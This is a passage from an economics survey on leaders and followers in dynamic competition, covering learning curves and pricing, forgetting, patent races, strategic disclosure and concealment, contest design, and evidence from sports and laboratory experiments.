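In the fierce equilibrium, each firm offers to pay the first buyer almost 35 to take its product. If one firm makes the first two sales, its unit cost falls to 6.34 and it charges 0.56, while its rival has a unit cost of 10 and charges 4.15. The rival has only a 2.7% chance of making the next sale, and if it fails, it has a 22% chance of leaving the market. But a single sale would keep it in the market for good, and prices would rise to between 5 and 6. The leader sells far below cost mainly to prevent that sale.

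These results assume that buyers consider only their own purchase. Airlines and governments buy repeatedly, and they may not want to face a monopolist later. In a 2002 model by Tracy Lewis and Huseyin Yildirim, a single permanent buyer spreads its orders to keep both suppliers competitive, even though this raises prices. Sweeting and colleagues studied cases between these two extremes by letting each buyer expect a given share of all future buyers' gains.

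Future buyers' gains are worth 115 if both firms survive and 35 if one becomes a monopolist, so even a small share of them can change a buyer's choice. At the same prices as before, a buyer that expects a tenth of future gains chooses the follower 31% of the time instead of 2.7%. Once the share exceeds about 14% (roughly seven equal buyers), the only remaining equilibrium is the one in which neither firm leaves. If product differentiation is four fifths of its original level, the share must be about half for this to happen.

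Buyers do not necessarily gain from this. In the example, they do best overall in the fierce equilibrium, because the early discounts outweigh the later monopoly prices.

The monopoly equilibria also require a steep learning curve. With the original degree of differentiation, Sweeting and colleagues found none when cost falls by less than about 20% per doubling, however short-sighted the buyers are. They cite Pankaj Ghemawat's 1985 survey of 97 studies, which found an average fall of 15%, so many real industries would not be at risk in this model. Their main numerical method can miss equilibria, so they also used a second method that searches specifically for equilibria in which an exit leads to permanent monopoly.

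### Why forgetting can protect a leader

Firms also lose know-how when workers leave or a production line stands idle. Besanko, Doraszelski, Kryukov and Satterthwaite showed in *Learning-by-Doing, Organizational Forgetting, and Industry Dynamics* (2010) that this forgetting can make the market much more concentrated, even though the leader has more know-how to lose.

In their model, one buyer arrives each period and neither firm can leave. The seller gains a unit of know-how, and then a firm with e units loses one with probability

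1 − (1 − δ)^e

so δ sets the rate of forgetting. Take δ = 0.08 and a cost that starts at 10, falls by 20% per doubling and stops falling at 15 units. If the firms split sales equally, each gains a unit half the time. Its know-how settles at about eight units, where it also loses one half the time, and its unit cost is about 5.1.

Suppose one firm makes 90% of the sales. It can hold more than 25 units of know-how, and its cost stays at the minimum of 4.2. Its rival forgets nearly as fast as it learns and is stuck at one or two units, with a cost of 8 to 10. Forgetting may keep the rival from ever reaching the minimum cost, which it would otherwise reach after about 140 sales by the two firms together. The cost gap helps the leader keep its 90% share.

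Forgetting also gives the leader more reason to deny sales to the follower, because a follower that misses a sale may lose know-how. The leader also has a reason to keep accumulating know-how after its costs have stopped falling, as a buffer against future forgetting.

Several equilibria can exist for the same technology because the firms' expectations can be self-fulfilling, as in the simulations of Budd and colleagues. A follower that expects the leader to cut its price sharply whenever the gap narrows competes less hard and stays behind. If it expects a milder response, it competes for sales and the lead fades. Without forgetting, know-how only increases, so the firms can work backward from the point where both have learned everything, and there is only one equilibrium.

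### Buyers who bargain

*Dynamic Seller Competition When Buyers Have Bargaining Power* (Deng, Jia and colleagues, 2026) changes how the firms set prices in this model. Each buyer negotiates a price with both sellers and then chooses between them. The buyers have some bargaining power but do not look ahead.

Powerful buyers reduce a leader's profit on each sale, but they also prolong its lead. A leader with a cost advantage normally keeps part of that advantage as a higher markup. Bargaining shrinks this markup more than the follower's, so the leader's price falls further and it makes more of the sales. These extra sales make its lead last longer, which makes the next sale more valuable to it.

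Deng, Jia and colleagues prove that, in a model with only two levels of know-how, the leader's chance of making the next sale rises steadily with buyers' bargaining power. With 30 levels, moderate bargaining power usually strengthens the leader's motive to win sales relative to the follower's, provided that forgetting isn't too fast. They also find only one equilibrium for each technology when buyers have at least a quarter of the bargaining power.

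Large buyers can therefore help the follower if they consider who will supply them later, or the leader if they only bargain hard over current purchases. However, the bargaining model does not let firms leave the market, so it cannot show whether early sales at low prices would drive a follower out.

### What chips and aircraft show

Irwin and Klenow (1994), in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, used quarterly firm-level data on seven generations of memory chips from 1974 to 1992. Costs fell by an average of 20% with each doubling of cumulative output, as in the opening example. Firms also learned from their rivals' output, but only a third as much per unit as from their own, and they learned as much from foreign rivals as from domestic ones.

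Spillovers of this size considerably reduce a leader's cost advantage. If each unit a rival makes adds a third as much to a firm's experience as one of its own, a leader with 100 units and a follower with 50 have the equivalent of 117 and 83. The follower's cost is then 11% higher than the leader's, instead of 25%. If other firms have made another 400 units, it is only about 5% higher. Irwin and Klenow also found that little learning carried over from one generation of chips to the next, so a leader in one generation had to build its advantage again in the next.

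These learning rates may be too high. Costs also fall because of outside technical progress, which is hard to separate from learning when output and time increase together. *Learning by Doing and Multiproduction Effects Over the Life Cycle*, which uses data on the same type of chip, found weaker learning after accounting for firms making several products at once. It also found that firms learn most early in a product's life, when a head start would matter most.

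Learning is not automatic either. According to *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing*, firms improved through deliberate work to raise the share of usable chips, and lost some of what they had learned when they moved a process to another factory. A follower can therefore learn more from each unit it produces by working harder, a possibility the models in this section rule out.

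The best-known estimate of forgetting comes from Lanier Benkard's *Learning and Forgetting* (2000), a study of Lockheed's L-1011 airliner. Deng, Jia and colleagues cite his finding that 4% of know-how disappeared each month. At that rate, a factory that stood idle for a year would lose 39% of its experience, and on a 20% learning curve its unit cost would rise by 17%.

Forgetting can hurt or help a leader. A leader that cuts production loses its advantage quickly. But if both firms produce steadily, each one's experience levels off at about 25 months of output, and their costs stop falling. A firm that outsells its rival two to one then keeps a 20% cost advantage. The gap in money also stays constant, whereas it shrank while both firms were moving down the flattening learning curve.

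### User data in place of experience

Online services can improve with use in much the same way, with user data taking the place of past output. Andrei Hagiu and Julian Wright model this in *Data-enabled learning, network effects, and competitive advantage* (2023). They distinguish learning across users, as when a map service uses one driver's location to warn others about traffic, from learning about a single user, as when a music service learns one listener's taste.

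Learning across users makes a service better for everyone, including people who have never used it, so it can help a leader attract new customers. What a service learns about one user helps only that user, so it mainly makes the leader's existing customers reluctant to switch to a follower. Hagiu and Wright found that a leader's advantage depends on the shape of the learning curve, how much more data the leader has, and what customers expect.

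*Competing with Big Data* (2021), by Jens Prüfer and Christoph Schottmüller, models two firms that repeatedly choose how much to invest in the quality of their services. A better service attracts more users, whose data make the next improvement cheaper. Under mild conditions, the market moves towards monopoly. Neither firm then has much reason to innovate, because improvements cost the follower too much and the leader no longer faces a serious threat. Prüfer and Schottmüller found that making the firms share user data can prevent this.

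That remedy works only if the follower's lack of data is what holds it back. Hunt Allcott and co-authors examined this for web search in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (2025), using a field experiment on American internet users and Microsoft's search records. They concluded that giving Microsoft access to Google's query and click data might have only a limited effect on market shares. Habit and mistaken beliefs about quality mattered more. A third of the Google users who were paid to try Microsoft's Bing for two weeks chose to stay with it.

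## What rivals can see of each other's progress

In Harris and Vickers's 1985 model of a patent race, the follower gives up because the leader would see and respond to any burst of effort. In the last of their three models, Fudenberg and colleagues examine what happens when firms learn of each other's work late.

### Sprinting unseen

Progress in this race does not depend on luck. The first firm to complete a fixed number of units of research wins a patent worth V. In each period, a firm can do nothing, complete one unit at a cost of c₁, or sprint and complete two at a cost of c₂, which is more than twice c₁. Each firm knows what its rival did up to the previous period but not what the rival is doing now. If both finish in the same period, the patent goes to the firm that has done more research in total, or is decided by a coin toss if their totals are equal.

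Suppose V = 100, c₁ = 5 and c₂ = 15. If the firms are level with six or fewer units to go, both sprint until the end. A follower two units behind quits, because even if it sprinted while the leader kept to the slower pace, it would still be one unit behind, and that position is worth nothing.

A follower one unit behind may still compete. Suppose the leader has one unit left and the follower has two. If the leader were certain to go slowly, the follower would sprint for an even chance of winning 100. If the follower were certain to sprint, the leader would sprint too. But then the follower would do better to quit, which would let the leader go slowly. Either firm would do worse if its rival could predict its choice, so both randomise.

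The leader sprints 70% of the time. A follower that sprints therefore has a 30% chance of catching up, which is worth 0.3 × 50 = 15, the cost of its sprint. The follower sprints 20% of the time and otherwise quits. A leader that sprints is sure of a profit of 85. If it goes slowly, it makes 95 when the follower quits and an average of 45 when the follower sprints, so its overall average is also 85. The lag therefore keeps the follower in the race, but the follower catches up only 6% of the time and its expected profit is zero.

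Fudenberg and colleagues write that a larger prize makes the follower work harder and leapfrogging more likely. This is true at distances from the finish where the follower would otherwise have quit. Where the follower was already competing, their equations imply that a larger prize makes it work less hard and leapfrogging less likely. If the prize in the example doubles to 200, the leader sprints 85% of the time and the follower only 10%.

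When firms see each other's progress only after a lag, a follower stays in the race only if its deficit is no more than the work the leader does at normal pace during one lag. Halving the lag halves the ground a firm can gain before its rival notices, and so halves the largest deficit at which a follower still competes. A follower six months behind may still compete if the lag is six months, but not if it is a week. As the lag approaches zero, every follower quits, a result called epsilon-preemption. Fudenberg and colleagues do not claim that a follower's position is always worthless, since with enough luck and a long enough lag it could expect a profit.

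The model suggests that visibility discourages followers, but seeing a rival's work can also help a follower catch up. American patent applications used to stay secret until the patent was granted. A 1999 law required most to be published after 18 months. In *Patent Publication and Technology Spillovers*, Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu (2018) expected that inventors who saw related applications earlier would file fewer duplicates, draw more on the newly published inventions, and take smaller steps beyond them.

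### When neither firm knows who is ahead

In the lag model, each firm eventually learns its rival's position. In practice, many laboratories learn nothing about a rival's progress until the rival publishes or applies for a patent, so until then they don't know whether they are ahead or behind.

Hopenhayn and Squintani (2011), in *Preemption Games with Private Information*, study two firms that each have an invention and improve it in secret at random times. Either can end the game by patenting what it has. Waiting may bring a better invention, but the rival may patent first. Each firm knows only how good its own invention is and that its rival has not patented yet.

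In some equilibrium models of patent races, a firm patents once its invention meets a certain standard. That standard falls over time because the longer the race lasts, the more each firm fears that its rival is about to patent.

If the firms could see each other's inventions, they would patent sooner. Suppose both would like to wait until their inventions are worth 100. A firm that sees its rival's invention reach 90 might patent its own at 80 to avoid losing. The rival can foresee this and patent earlier still. Secrecy weakens this reasoning because neither firm knows how close the other is. It therefore delays disclosure but gives the firms more time to improve their inventions.

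Stronger patents can have the same effect. They raise both the value of today's invention and the value of waiting for a better one, and the second increase can be larger when research is expensive. In a second paper, Hopenhayn and Squintani show that whether stronger rights make firms patent earlier or later depends on which increase is larger.

### Hiding a breakthrough

A firm that has made an intermediate breakthrough may gain if its rival keeps looking for the same thing. In *Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races*, Kim and Poggi (2025) model two firms developing a product such as a vaccine. Each firm can develop the product with an old technology at hazard rate λ_L, or first look for a new technology, which it finds at rate μ and which raises the development rate to λ_H.

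Suppose these rates are 0.2, 0.4 and 1 a year. The old route takes five years on average, and the new one takes 2.5 + 1 = 3.5. A firm with no rival would choose the new route, but a firm whose rival is about to finish may do better with the old one, which at least offers some chance of immediate success. If the rival's hazard rate is h, the firm's chance of winning is λ_L/(λ_L + h) by the old route and

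[μ/(μ + h)] × [λ_H/(λ_H + h)]

by the new one. These are equal when

h = μλ_H/λ_L − μ − λ_H

which is 0.6 in the example. A firm that knows its rival has the new technology faces a hazard rate of 1, so it falls back on the old one.

If breakthroughs are secret, the firm has to guess whether its rival has the new technology. The rival has more chances to make the breakthrough as time passes, but a rival with the technology would probably have finished within several years, so the continuing race is evidence that the rival lacks it. In the example, the firm's estimate of the chance that its rival has the technology never exceeds 40%. The expected hazard rate therefore stays below 0.6, and the firm keeps looking for the new technology indefinitely.

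The leader has a reason to keep its breakthrough secret, because a follower that knows about it and falls back on the old technology wins 17% of the time, while one that doesn't know wins only 14% of the time. The leader could instead patent the breakthrough and license it to the follower. Both firms would then work with the faster technology, which saves research costs, but the licence fee has to leave the follower with at least what its 17% chance is worth, or it would rather fall back on the old technology.

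Whether the leader does better to patent its breakthrough or conceal it depends on the size of the prize. Suppose the law always lets a firm keep using a technology it discovered independently before a rival patented it. The leader in the example then patents and licenses when the prize is less than 29 times a firm's annual research cost. It conceals the breakthrough when the prize is larger, so a large prize can slow innovation even though it makes firms keener to win. If this legal protection fails more than a quarter of the time, patenting is better whatever the prize, because a firm that keeps its discovery secret risks losing the right to use it.

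The result depends on the follower having an alternative to searching for the new technology. If the follower would keep searching even after learning of the breakthrough, secrecy has no such advantage, and the leader always does better by licensing.

Firms can also conceal failures. In *The Role of Information in Innovation and Competition* (2016), Ufuk Akcigit and Qingmin Liu model two firms that choose between research lines, one of which may be a dead end. A firm that discovers the dead end says nothing, because it benefits when its rival wastes time there. Suppose each firm would need an average of one year to discover the dead end. On average, the first discovery comes after six months, and the other firm then spends another year repeating the work. Akcigit and Liu also find that firms abandon the risky line too early. They describe a scheme that would reward firms for promptly sharing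 what they know.

When a leader privately learns that an approach doesn't work, it gains a lead that its rival cannot see. The follower therefore isn't discouraged and keeps working on the failed approach, which may help the leader as much as discouraging the follower would.

### Revealing a lead to make a rival quit

A leader may also choose to reveal its progress. In *Strategic Disclosure of Intermediate Research Results* (Gill, 2004), it can do so after the first of two stages. Disclosure proves that the leader is serious, which may persuade the follower to quit, but it may also help the follower's research.

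Each firm's first-stage result is a random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. A firm that continues pays a development cost c and gets a final product whose value lies between its first-stage result and 1. If both firms continue, competition reduces each product's value to a fraction α. The leader gets its result first and decides whether to continue and whether to disclose the result. If the follower's own result is worse, disclosure closes a fraction s of the gap.

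Suppose c = 0.6, α = 0.8 and s = 0.5. A firm that is sure its rival has quit will continue with a result of at least 0.2, because the average value of its product is then at least 0.6. A firm that is sure its rival will continue needs at least 0.5. In equilibrium, the leader behaves as follows:

- With a result below 1/3, it quits.
- With a result between 1/3 and 2/3, it continues and discloses the result.
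- With a result above 2/3, it continues in secret.

A leader discloses a middling lead but hides a large one. A follower that sees no disclosure cannot tell whether the leader has quit or has an excellent result, which are equally likely, so it continues if its own result is at least 1/3. Disclosing a result of 0.5 lowers the chance that the follower continues from 67% to 50%, but disclosing a result of 0.8 would help the follower so much that the chance would rise to 80%.

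If disclosure closed only a third of the gap, the leader would disclose its result whenever it continued. If development were cheap enough, the leader would disclose nothing, because the follower would continue anyway. The leader also discloses nothing when competition between the final products is fierce and costs are moderate. The follower then assumes the leader is continuing, so disclosure would help the follower without deterring it further.

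Gill suggests that Boeing's early announcements about its 7E7 airliner, later renamed the 787, may have been strategic disclosure of this kind. He also cites a survey of 123 important software products announced between 1985 and 1995, 60% of which were announced at least six months before launch. In Gill's model, the leader can prove its result, whereas Microsoft's competitors complained that it sometimes announced software it had not yet developed.

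Drug research provides more direct evidence. Valentine, Zhang and Zheng (2024), in *Strategic Scientific Disclosure*, describe a separate study by Zhang of companies that publish clinical trial results. Competitors became less likely to start new trials in an area after a leader there published its results, but more likely to do so after a laggard did. The first finding fits Gill's account of deterrence. The second suggests that news of a rival's progress discourages competitors only if the rival is ahead.

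### Publishing to block a patent

A follower can stop the leader from winning by publishing its own findings. Patent offices refuse patents on inventions that are not new or are obvious given what others have already published, so publishing raises the standard the leader's invention has to meet.

*Defensive Publications in an R&D Race* (Bar, 2006) models a race with several stages, in which a firm publishes when it is behind and its rival is close to winning. Publication sets both firms back, which lengthens the race.

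A follower might want publication to lengthen the race, because the same deficit then matters less. Suppose the leader needs one more success, the follower needs three, and each success is equally likely to go to either firm. The follower wins 12.5% of the time. If publication adds two steps for both firms, the leader needs three successes and the follower five, and the follower wins 23% of the time.

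Because the prize now comes later, the follower has to be patient. Bar finds that firms are more likely to publish if they are patient and if each research attempt is likely to succeed.

The America Invents Act of 2011 gave followers more time to block a patent by publishing. Previously, a U.S. patent went to the first firm to make the invention, so a rival had to publish before the date of invention. Since the new rule took effect in 2013, the patent has gone to the first inventor to file an application, so a rival can publish until the filing date.

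Valentine and colleagues compared firms' publications in different fields of technology between 2008 and 2015. They counted a firm as a laggard in a field if the share of its patents in that field was in the bottom quarter among competing firms. After the reform, firms filed fewer patents in the fields where they lagged and were more likely to leave those fields. But they published more scientific papers in them, relative to fields where they did not lag. Patent examiners also became more likely to reject applications from the laggards' competitors as obvious or not new.

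The increase in publication was larger among firms that were short of money and firms whose inventors changed employers more often. Firms in the second group presumably knew more about their rivals' progress, which a firm needs to know to time a publication well. A weakness of the study is that its measure of lagging depends on how a firm divides its patents among fields, so a very large firm could have more patents in a field than a small specialist and still count as a laggard.

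Defensive publication was common before the reform too. Henkel and Pangerl (2008) conducted 56 interviews, including with most of the industrial companies in Germany's main share index. They found that 70% of the companies in their sample published inventions defensively, and that some published up to a third of their inventions this way. Firms may do this simply to make sure that nobody can later stop them from using their inventions, so the finding does not show that the companies were behind when they published.

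### When an organiser should show the standings

The organiser of a research contest can decide what the competitors see. If the organiser wants as much effort as possible, the discouragement effect is a reason to hide the standings. In Klumpp and Polborn's best-of-three contest, the players spend less when they fight the battles one after another than when they fight all three at once. Hiding the results of earlier battles would remove this difference, because the players would have nothing to respond to.

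Hiding progress can backfire, however, when nobody knows whether the problem has a solution. In *Contests for Experimentation* (2017), Marina Halac, Navin Kartik and Qingmin Liu study contestants who grow more pessimistic as they fail. The organiser chooses how to divide the prize and whether to announce successes.

Suppose there is an even chance that the problem can be solved. If it can, each of two researchers finds the solution at a rate of one a year while working. The prize is 1, and work costs 0.2 a year. Solving their model for this case gives:

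| Contest | How long each works without success | Chance that somebody succeeds, if the problem can be solved |
|---|---|---|
| First to succeed takes all, success announced | 8 months | 75% |
| First to succeed takes all, success hidden | 7 months | 69% |
| All who succeed share equally, success hidden | 11 months | 84% |

If the organiser announces successes, each researcher infers from the lack of an announcement that the other has failed too, and both become more pessimistic. Hiding successes prevents this, but in a winner-take-all contest each researcher then worries that the other has already won the prize. Sharing the prize reduces that worry. Halac, Kartik and Liu prove that immediate announcements work best in a winner-take-all contest, but that hiding successes and sharing the prize equally can work better still.

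News of a rival's progress can also encourage a follower by showing that progress is possible. In *Designing Dynamic Contests* (2019), Kostas Bimpikis, Shayan Ehsani and Mohamed Mostagir model contestants who learn from each other's partial progress whether a project is feasible. A follower also learns from this news that it is behind, which can discourage it, so the organiser has to choose when to release the news and can use intermediate awards to release it.

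*Optimal Feedback in Contests* (2023), by Jeffrey Ely and co-authors, also recommends releasing information at intervals. The organiser wants as much effort as possible for a fixed prize but can observe effort only through occasional successes. In the best contest that Ely and his co-authors find, contestants always know about their own successes but learn about their rivals' only at the end of fixed periods. Those who succeed share the prize equally.

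Jorge Lemus and Guillermo Marshall tested the effect of visible standings in *Dynamic Tournament Design* (2021). They used data from Kaggle, a website that hosts contests to make the most accurate predictions from a dataset. Contestants can submit many times, and a public leaderboard shows their scores. Lemus and Marshall estimated a model of how contestants decide whether to continue, then simulated the same contests without a leaderboard. They also ran an experiment with student contests, some with a leaderboard and some without. Both methods indicated that, on average, a leaderboard improved the results.

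This is consistent with the finding that visibility drives out followers in the lag model, because a follower can catch up faster on Kaggle. In the lag model, a follower gains at most one unit per period, and only if the leader is going slowly. A Kaggle contestant with a better idea can go from the bottom of the leaderboard to the top with one submission, so seeing a higher score is less of a reason to quit.

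## Evidence from sports and laboratory contests

Company accounts seldom show how hard a firm is working on any one project. Economists have therefore turned to sports, where thousands of contests follow the same rules, and to laboratory experiments, where they can measure effort directly.

Sports results are easy to misread because the players who win early are, on average, the better players. Suppose the stronger of two tennis players has an 80% chance of winning any set. The winner of the first set also wins the second 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. This looks like increasing dominance even though neither player has changed anything after the first set.

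An early win may cause later ones for several reasons. The discouragement effect may make the loser ease off, which gives the winner an advantage that economists call strategic momentum. Winning may also give a player confidence that helps whatever the stakes, which is called psychological momentum. Finally, both players may learn from the result who is stronger, which changes what they expect from further effort.

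### Sets and points in tennis

Malueg and Yates (2010), in *Testing Contest Theory*, used betting odds to identify equally skilled opponents in professional best-of-three tennis matches. Theory predicts that such matches end in two sets more often than in three, because the loser of the first set has less to gain from winning the second than the opponent does. In a third set, the stakes are equal again, so each player should win half the time. The data supported both predictions.

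However, hidden differences in form could produce the same pattern. Odds set before a match can't fully reflect how well each player will play that day. If one player, unknown to the bookmakers, has a 66% chance of winning each set, the match ends in two sets 55% of the time even if nobody's effort changes. Neither player looks like the favourite in the third set, since either may be in better form.

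*Does Success Breed Success?* (Gauriot and Page, 2019) avoided this problem by looking at points where the ball bounced very close to a line. Whether such a ball lands in or out is nearly random, so the winner of the point is no better on average than the loser. An earlier version of the study describes the data as ball-tracking records from matches in 2005–2009. According to *Like an economist at Wimbledon*, an article by the economics consultancy Oxera, the analysis used only bounces within 6 cm of a line.

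Winning such a point raised the chance of winning the next one among men, but not among women. The result for men is good evidence that success itself matters, and it fits strategic momentum. But a lucky point can also raise a player's confidence, and the method can't separate that effect from strategic momentum. The result for women is hard to explain by strategy alone, because women play under much the same scoring rules and so face similar incentives.

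### Teams just behind at half-time

Jonah Berger and Devin Pope argued in 2011 that being slightly behind can help. In their account, a team treats its opponent's score as a goal, and people work harder when they are just short of a goal than when they have just passed it. They studied more than 60,000 basketball games and estimated that trailing slightly at half-time raised a professional team's chance of winning by 5.8 to 8.0 percentage points. The effect in college games was smaller and not always statistically significant.

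Klein Teeselink, van den Assem and van Dolder (2020), in *Does Losing Lead to Winning?*, repeated the test in four sports. They plotted the home team's chance of winning against its half-time lead and looked for a jump where the lead changes sign. In professional basketball, each extra point of lead adds about four percentage points to the chance of winning, so a team one point behind should win about eight percentage points less often than a team one point ahead. For the seasons Berger and Pope had studied, they estimated a jump of 8.3 percentage points, which would cancel that disadvantage.

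| Matches | Number | Effect of trailing slightly (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| NBA, Berger and Pope's seasons | 17,535 | 8.3 | 1.6 to 15.0 |
| NBA, other seasons | 17,001 | 0.9 | −5.6 to 7.4 |
| College basketball, Berger and Pope's seasons | 40,216 | 2.1 | −2.4 to 6.7 |
| College basketball, later seasons | 53,751 | −0.1 | −4.3 to 4.0 |
| Women's NBA | 4,499 | 6.0 | −8.4 to 20.4 |
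| Australian football | 21,567 | −2.3 | −7.0 to 2.5 |
| American football | 17,614 | −0.1 | −9.3 to 9.1 |
| Rugby | 13,085 | 3.6 | −4.2 to 11.4 |
| All matches not in the original study | 127,517 | 0.0 | −2.5 to 2.5 |

The effect appears only in the original professional seasons. No single sample was large enough to detect an effect of 5.8 points reliably, so any one of the null results could be due to chance. But the new matches combined gave a 99.6% chance of detecting an effect of that size. The first finding was probably a fluke or the result of something peculiar to those seasons.

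This is also evidence against a sudden drop in motivation when a team falls slightly behind. It is weaker evidence against epsilon-preemption, because a basketball team can't leave at half-time to save the effort of playing the second half. The method can detect only a jump where the gap is zero, so it would miss discouragement that builds gradually as the gap grows.

### Golfers facing a superstar

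A much stronger rival may also discourage a competitor, even before anyone has taken the lead. In *Quitters Never Win*, Brown (2011) tested this by comparing professional golfers' scores in tournaments with and without Tiger Woods. When he took part, other golfers needed about 0.2 more strokes in the first round and 0.8 more over the whole tournament. Brown found no sign that riskier play or media attention explained the difference. In Kellogg Insight, a business school magazine, she added that the effect disappeared when Woods was in a slump.

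Robert Connolly and Richard Rendleman challenged Brown's finding in 2014, arguing that it was sensitive to which tournaments the sample included and to how Brown had calculated the margin of error. Players in a tournament face the same conditions, such as wet grass and hole positions, so a hundred poor scores in a hard week are closer to one independent observation than to a hundred.

In *Do Tournaments with Superstars Encourage or Discourage Competition?*, Babington, Goerg and Kitchens (2017) show how much the measured effect of Tiger Woods's presence depends on which results are compared. In the raw data, top-ranked golfers score six strokes worse over a tournament with Woods than over one without him, mostly because the tournaments he entered differed from those he skipped. Comparing the same player's results on the same course, and adjusting for weather and prize money, reduces the difference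 to about one stroke.

With the fuller set of tournaments, the first-round effect on top-ranked players was 0.68 strokes. This was clearly significant if scores were assumed to be correlated only within a player's season, but borderline if they were also assumed to be correlated within a tournament. Over the whole tournament, the estimate was 1.1 strokes worse, with a 95% interval from about 0.9 better to 3.1 worse. These data can't establish a superstar effect or rule out one as large as Brown's.

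Babington and colleagues also looked at women's golf, where Annika Sörenstam was dominant, and at alpine skiing, where Hermann Maier and Lindsey Vonn were. They found no reliable effect on the highest-ranked competitors. In the men's downhill, lower-ranked skiers were more likely to finish when Maier raced, and their times were if anything slower. These skiers may have been more cautious, whereas in the gambling models a weaker competitor takes more risk.

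Golf is a weak test of discouragement because even a golfer with no hope of beating Tiger Woods can still earn a lot by playing well, unlike a firm with no hope of winning a patent race. The winner of a men's tournament gets 18% of the prize money, the runner-up gets 10.8%, and about half the field gets something.

### Risk and pressure in weightlifting

Weightlifters announce the weight they will attempt before they lift it, so researchers can measure risk-taking separately from performance. Only successful lifts count, and a heavier attempt is more likely to fail. Genakos and Pagliero (2012), in *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments*, studied 3,763 athletes at the Olympics and at World and European Championships between 1990 and 2006. Their 41,550 observations let them compare the same athlete in different positions.

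Athletes' risk-taking first rose and then fell with distance from the lead. An athlete in sixth place announced a weight 1.8 kg heavier than when in first place, a difference equal to half the usual increase between attempts. Further down the ranking, athletes became more cautious, and beyond seventeenth place they took no more risk than the leader.

The first part of this pattern fits the idea that followers prefer a gamble, but the second doesn't fit the simplest version of that idea, in which the competitor furthest behind has the least to lose. Genakos and Pagliero suggest that athletes further down the ranking are less likely to catch the leaders, so attempting a heavy weight is less likely to help them. In a two-firm race, neither firm is in the position of the athlete in seventeenth place, who may only be trying to stay ahead of the one in eighteenth.

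Athletes also performed worse near the top. An athlete was at least 10% more likely to succeed at a given weight when in sixth place than when in first. Pressure is a better explanation than reduced effort, because Olympic leaders seem unlikely to have been trying less hard, and failures were also more common in closer or more prestigious competitions. A leader can therefore lose ground without easing off, but an observer who saw only the results might think it was resting on its past work.

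In *Reference Points, Risk-Taking Behavior, and Competitive Outcomes in Sequential Settings*, Nishihata and Otani (2024) found a different effect of pressure on those in front. They used a public archive of official results from bench-press competitions, mostly from amateurs competing without prize money. Lifters attempted heavier weights when a rival was close, whether above or below them. They were slightly more likely to succeed when defending their rank, but less likely when trying to overtake, especially on the last attempt.

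Their simulations suggest that without this pressure many lifters would choose lighter weights and still succeed less often, although some would do better. Pressure thus hurts leaders in one of these two sports and challengers in the other, so it is hard to predict whom it would hurt in a research race.

### Races in the laboratory

The sports studies infer effort from results, but in most laboratory contests subjects buy their chances of winning with money or tokens, so the experimenter sees exactly how much each spends. *Best-of-Three Contests* gives this as the reason for using an experiment. The paper is an early version of work that Shakun Mago, Roman Sheremeta and Andrew Yates published in 2013.

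The subjects played a best-of-three Tullock contest, in which theory predicts that the leader will outspend the follower in the second battle. Their spending was consistent with strategic momentum and showed no evidence of psychological momentum. As the theory also predicts, contests were less likely to end in two battles when single battles carried prizes or luck played a larger role. But subjects spent significantly more than predicted in every version.

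Other experiments fit the theory less well. In Daniel Zizzo's *Racing with uncertainty*, leaders did not outspend followers who were only moderately behind. In Breitmoser, Tan and Zizzo's test of perpetual races, subjects responded much less to small parameter changes than theory predicts. They invested most when they were close together, and in most versions of the game one of them ended up with an entrenched lead.

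That result supports increasing dominance, though for reasons the equilibrium theory doesn't fully explain. If people respond only weakly to the exact parameters, the detailed conditions in the perpetual-race models may matter less in practice than the general tendency to compete hardest when they are level.

The most precise prediction is that equally strong players in a tug-of-war in which each battle is an all-pay auction will fight only one battle. Deck and Sheremeta found that subjects often bid less than predicted in the first battle and more than predicted in later ones. Bids tended to rise as the contest went on instead of collapsing. Requiring a larger margin of victory also reduced bidding more than a smaller prize or greater impatience did, although the experimenters had chosen the three changes to have the same predicted effect.

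Followers in the laboratory do get discouraged, but they rarely quit as completely as theory predicts. This can reverse predictions about total spending. In Mago and Sheremeta's best-of-three experiment, the winner of the first battle did gain an advantage, but contrary to the theory, subjects spent more when they fought the battles one after another than all at once. They overspent in every battle. The experimenters suggested that this was because subjects enjoyed winning and were reluctant to abandon a contest in which they had already spent money.

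### How overspending keeps followers in the race

Overspending is common in contest experiments. Sheremeta reviewed 30 of them in 2013 and found that subjects in the median experiment spent 72% more than the equilibrium amount. In a two-player lottery for a prize of 1, each player spends 0.25 in equilibrium. At 72% more, each spends 0.43, and together they use up 86% of the prize instead of half. Sheremeta also reported an experiment in which more than 40% of subjects paid to compete for a prize worth nothing, so some must have either valued winning for its own sake or misunderstood the game.

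A taste for winning acts like the prizes for single battles in Konrad and Kovenock's model. For example, each player in the best-of-three lottery with a prize of 1 might also get pleasure worth 0.25 from every battle it wins. In the second battle, the leader's stake then rises from 0.75 to 0.94 and the follower's from 0.25 to 0.56. Their combined spending on that battle nearly doubles, from 0.19 to 0.35, and the leader's chance of winning it falls from 75% to 62.5%.

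The same motive can therefore lead contestants to overspend and followers to keep competing. The leader is still the favourite in this example, which may be why experiments often confirm the direction of the discouragement effect but not its size.

*How success breeds success* (Descamps, Ke and Page, 2022) casts doubt on the strategic explanation. Subjects performed a real task in which chance affected who succeeded early, and an early success made a later one more likely. The researchers removed the strategic features of the competition one after another and found no evidence that unequal incentives explained the effect. Subjects seemed instead to treat their first result as information about who was better.

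This needn't contradict the best-of-three experiment. Players who buy lottery tickets with tokens have equal abilities and know it, so they learn nothing about their strength from winning a battle. In a real task, people are unsure how good they are, so a lucky win can mislead them about their ability, as Klumpp and Polborn warned about primaries.

### From players to firms

Firms are probably closer to the subjects with a real task, since they seldom know how capable their rivals are. An early breakthrough could discourage a rival even if it came from luck and hardly changed the rival's stake. Firms should also have less incentive to work when the next success brings less, because this effect doesn't depend on who is competing.

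Quitting is harder to study with athletes. A tennis player who loses the first set has already travelled to the tournament, and playing on requires little more than effort. A firm that falls behind can cancel a project and spend the money on another, so preemption should be more common among firms than among athletes. Laboratory subjects can save their tokens by quitting, but they have little else to do for the rest of the experiment, which may be one reason they keep bidding.

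In most sports, a success adds to the score without making the next success easier. Research can leave a firm with knowledge, staff and tools that help with the next advance, so we can learn almost nothing from sports about whether such advantages make a leader relax or press on. Athletes can also see the score, while laboratories often can't see how far their rivals have got.

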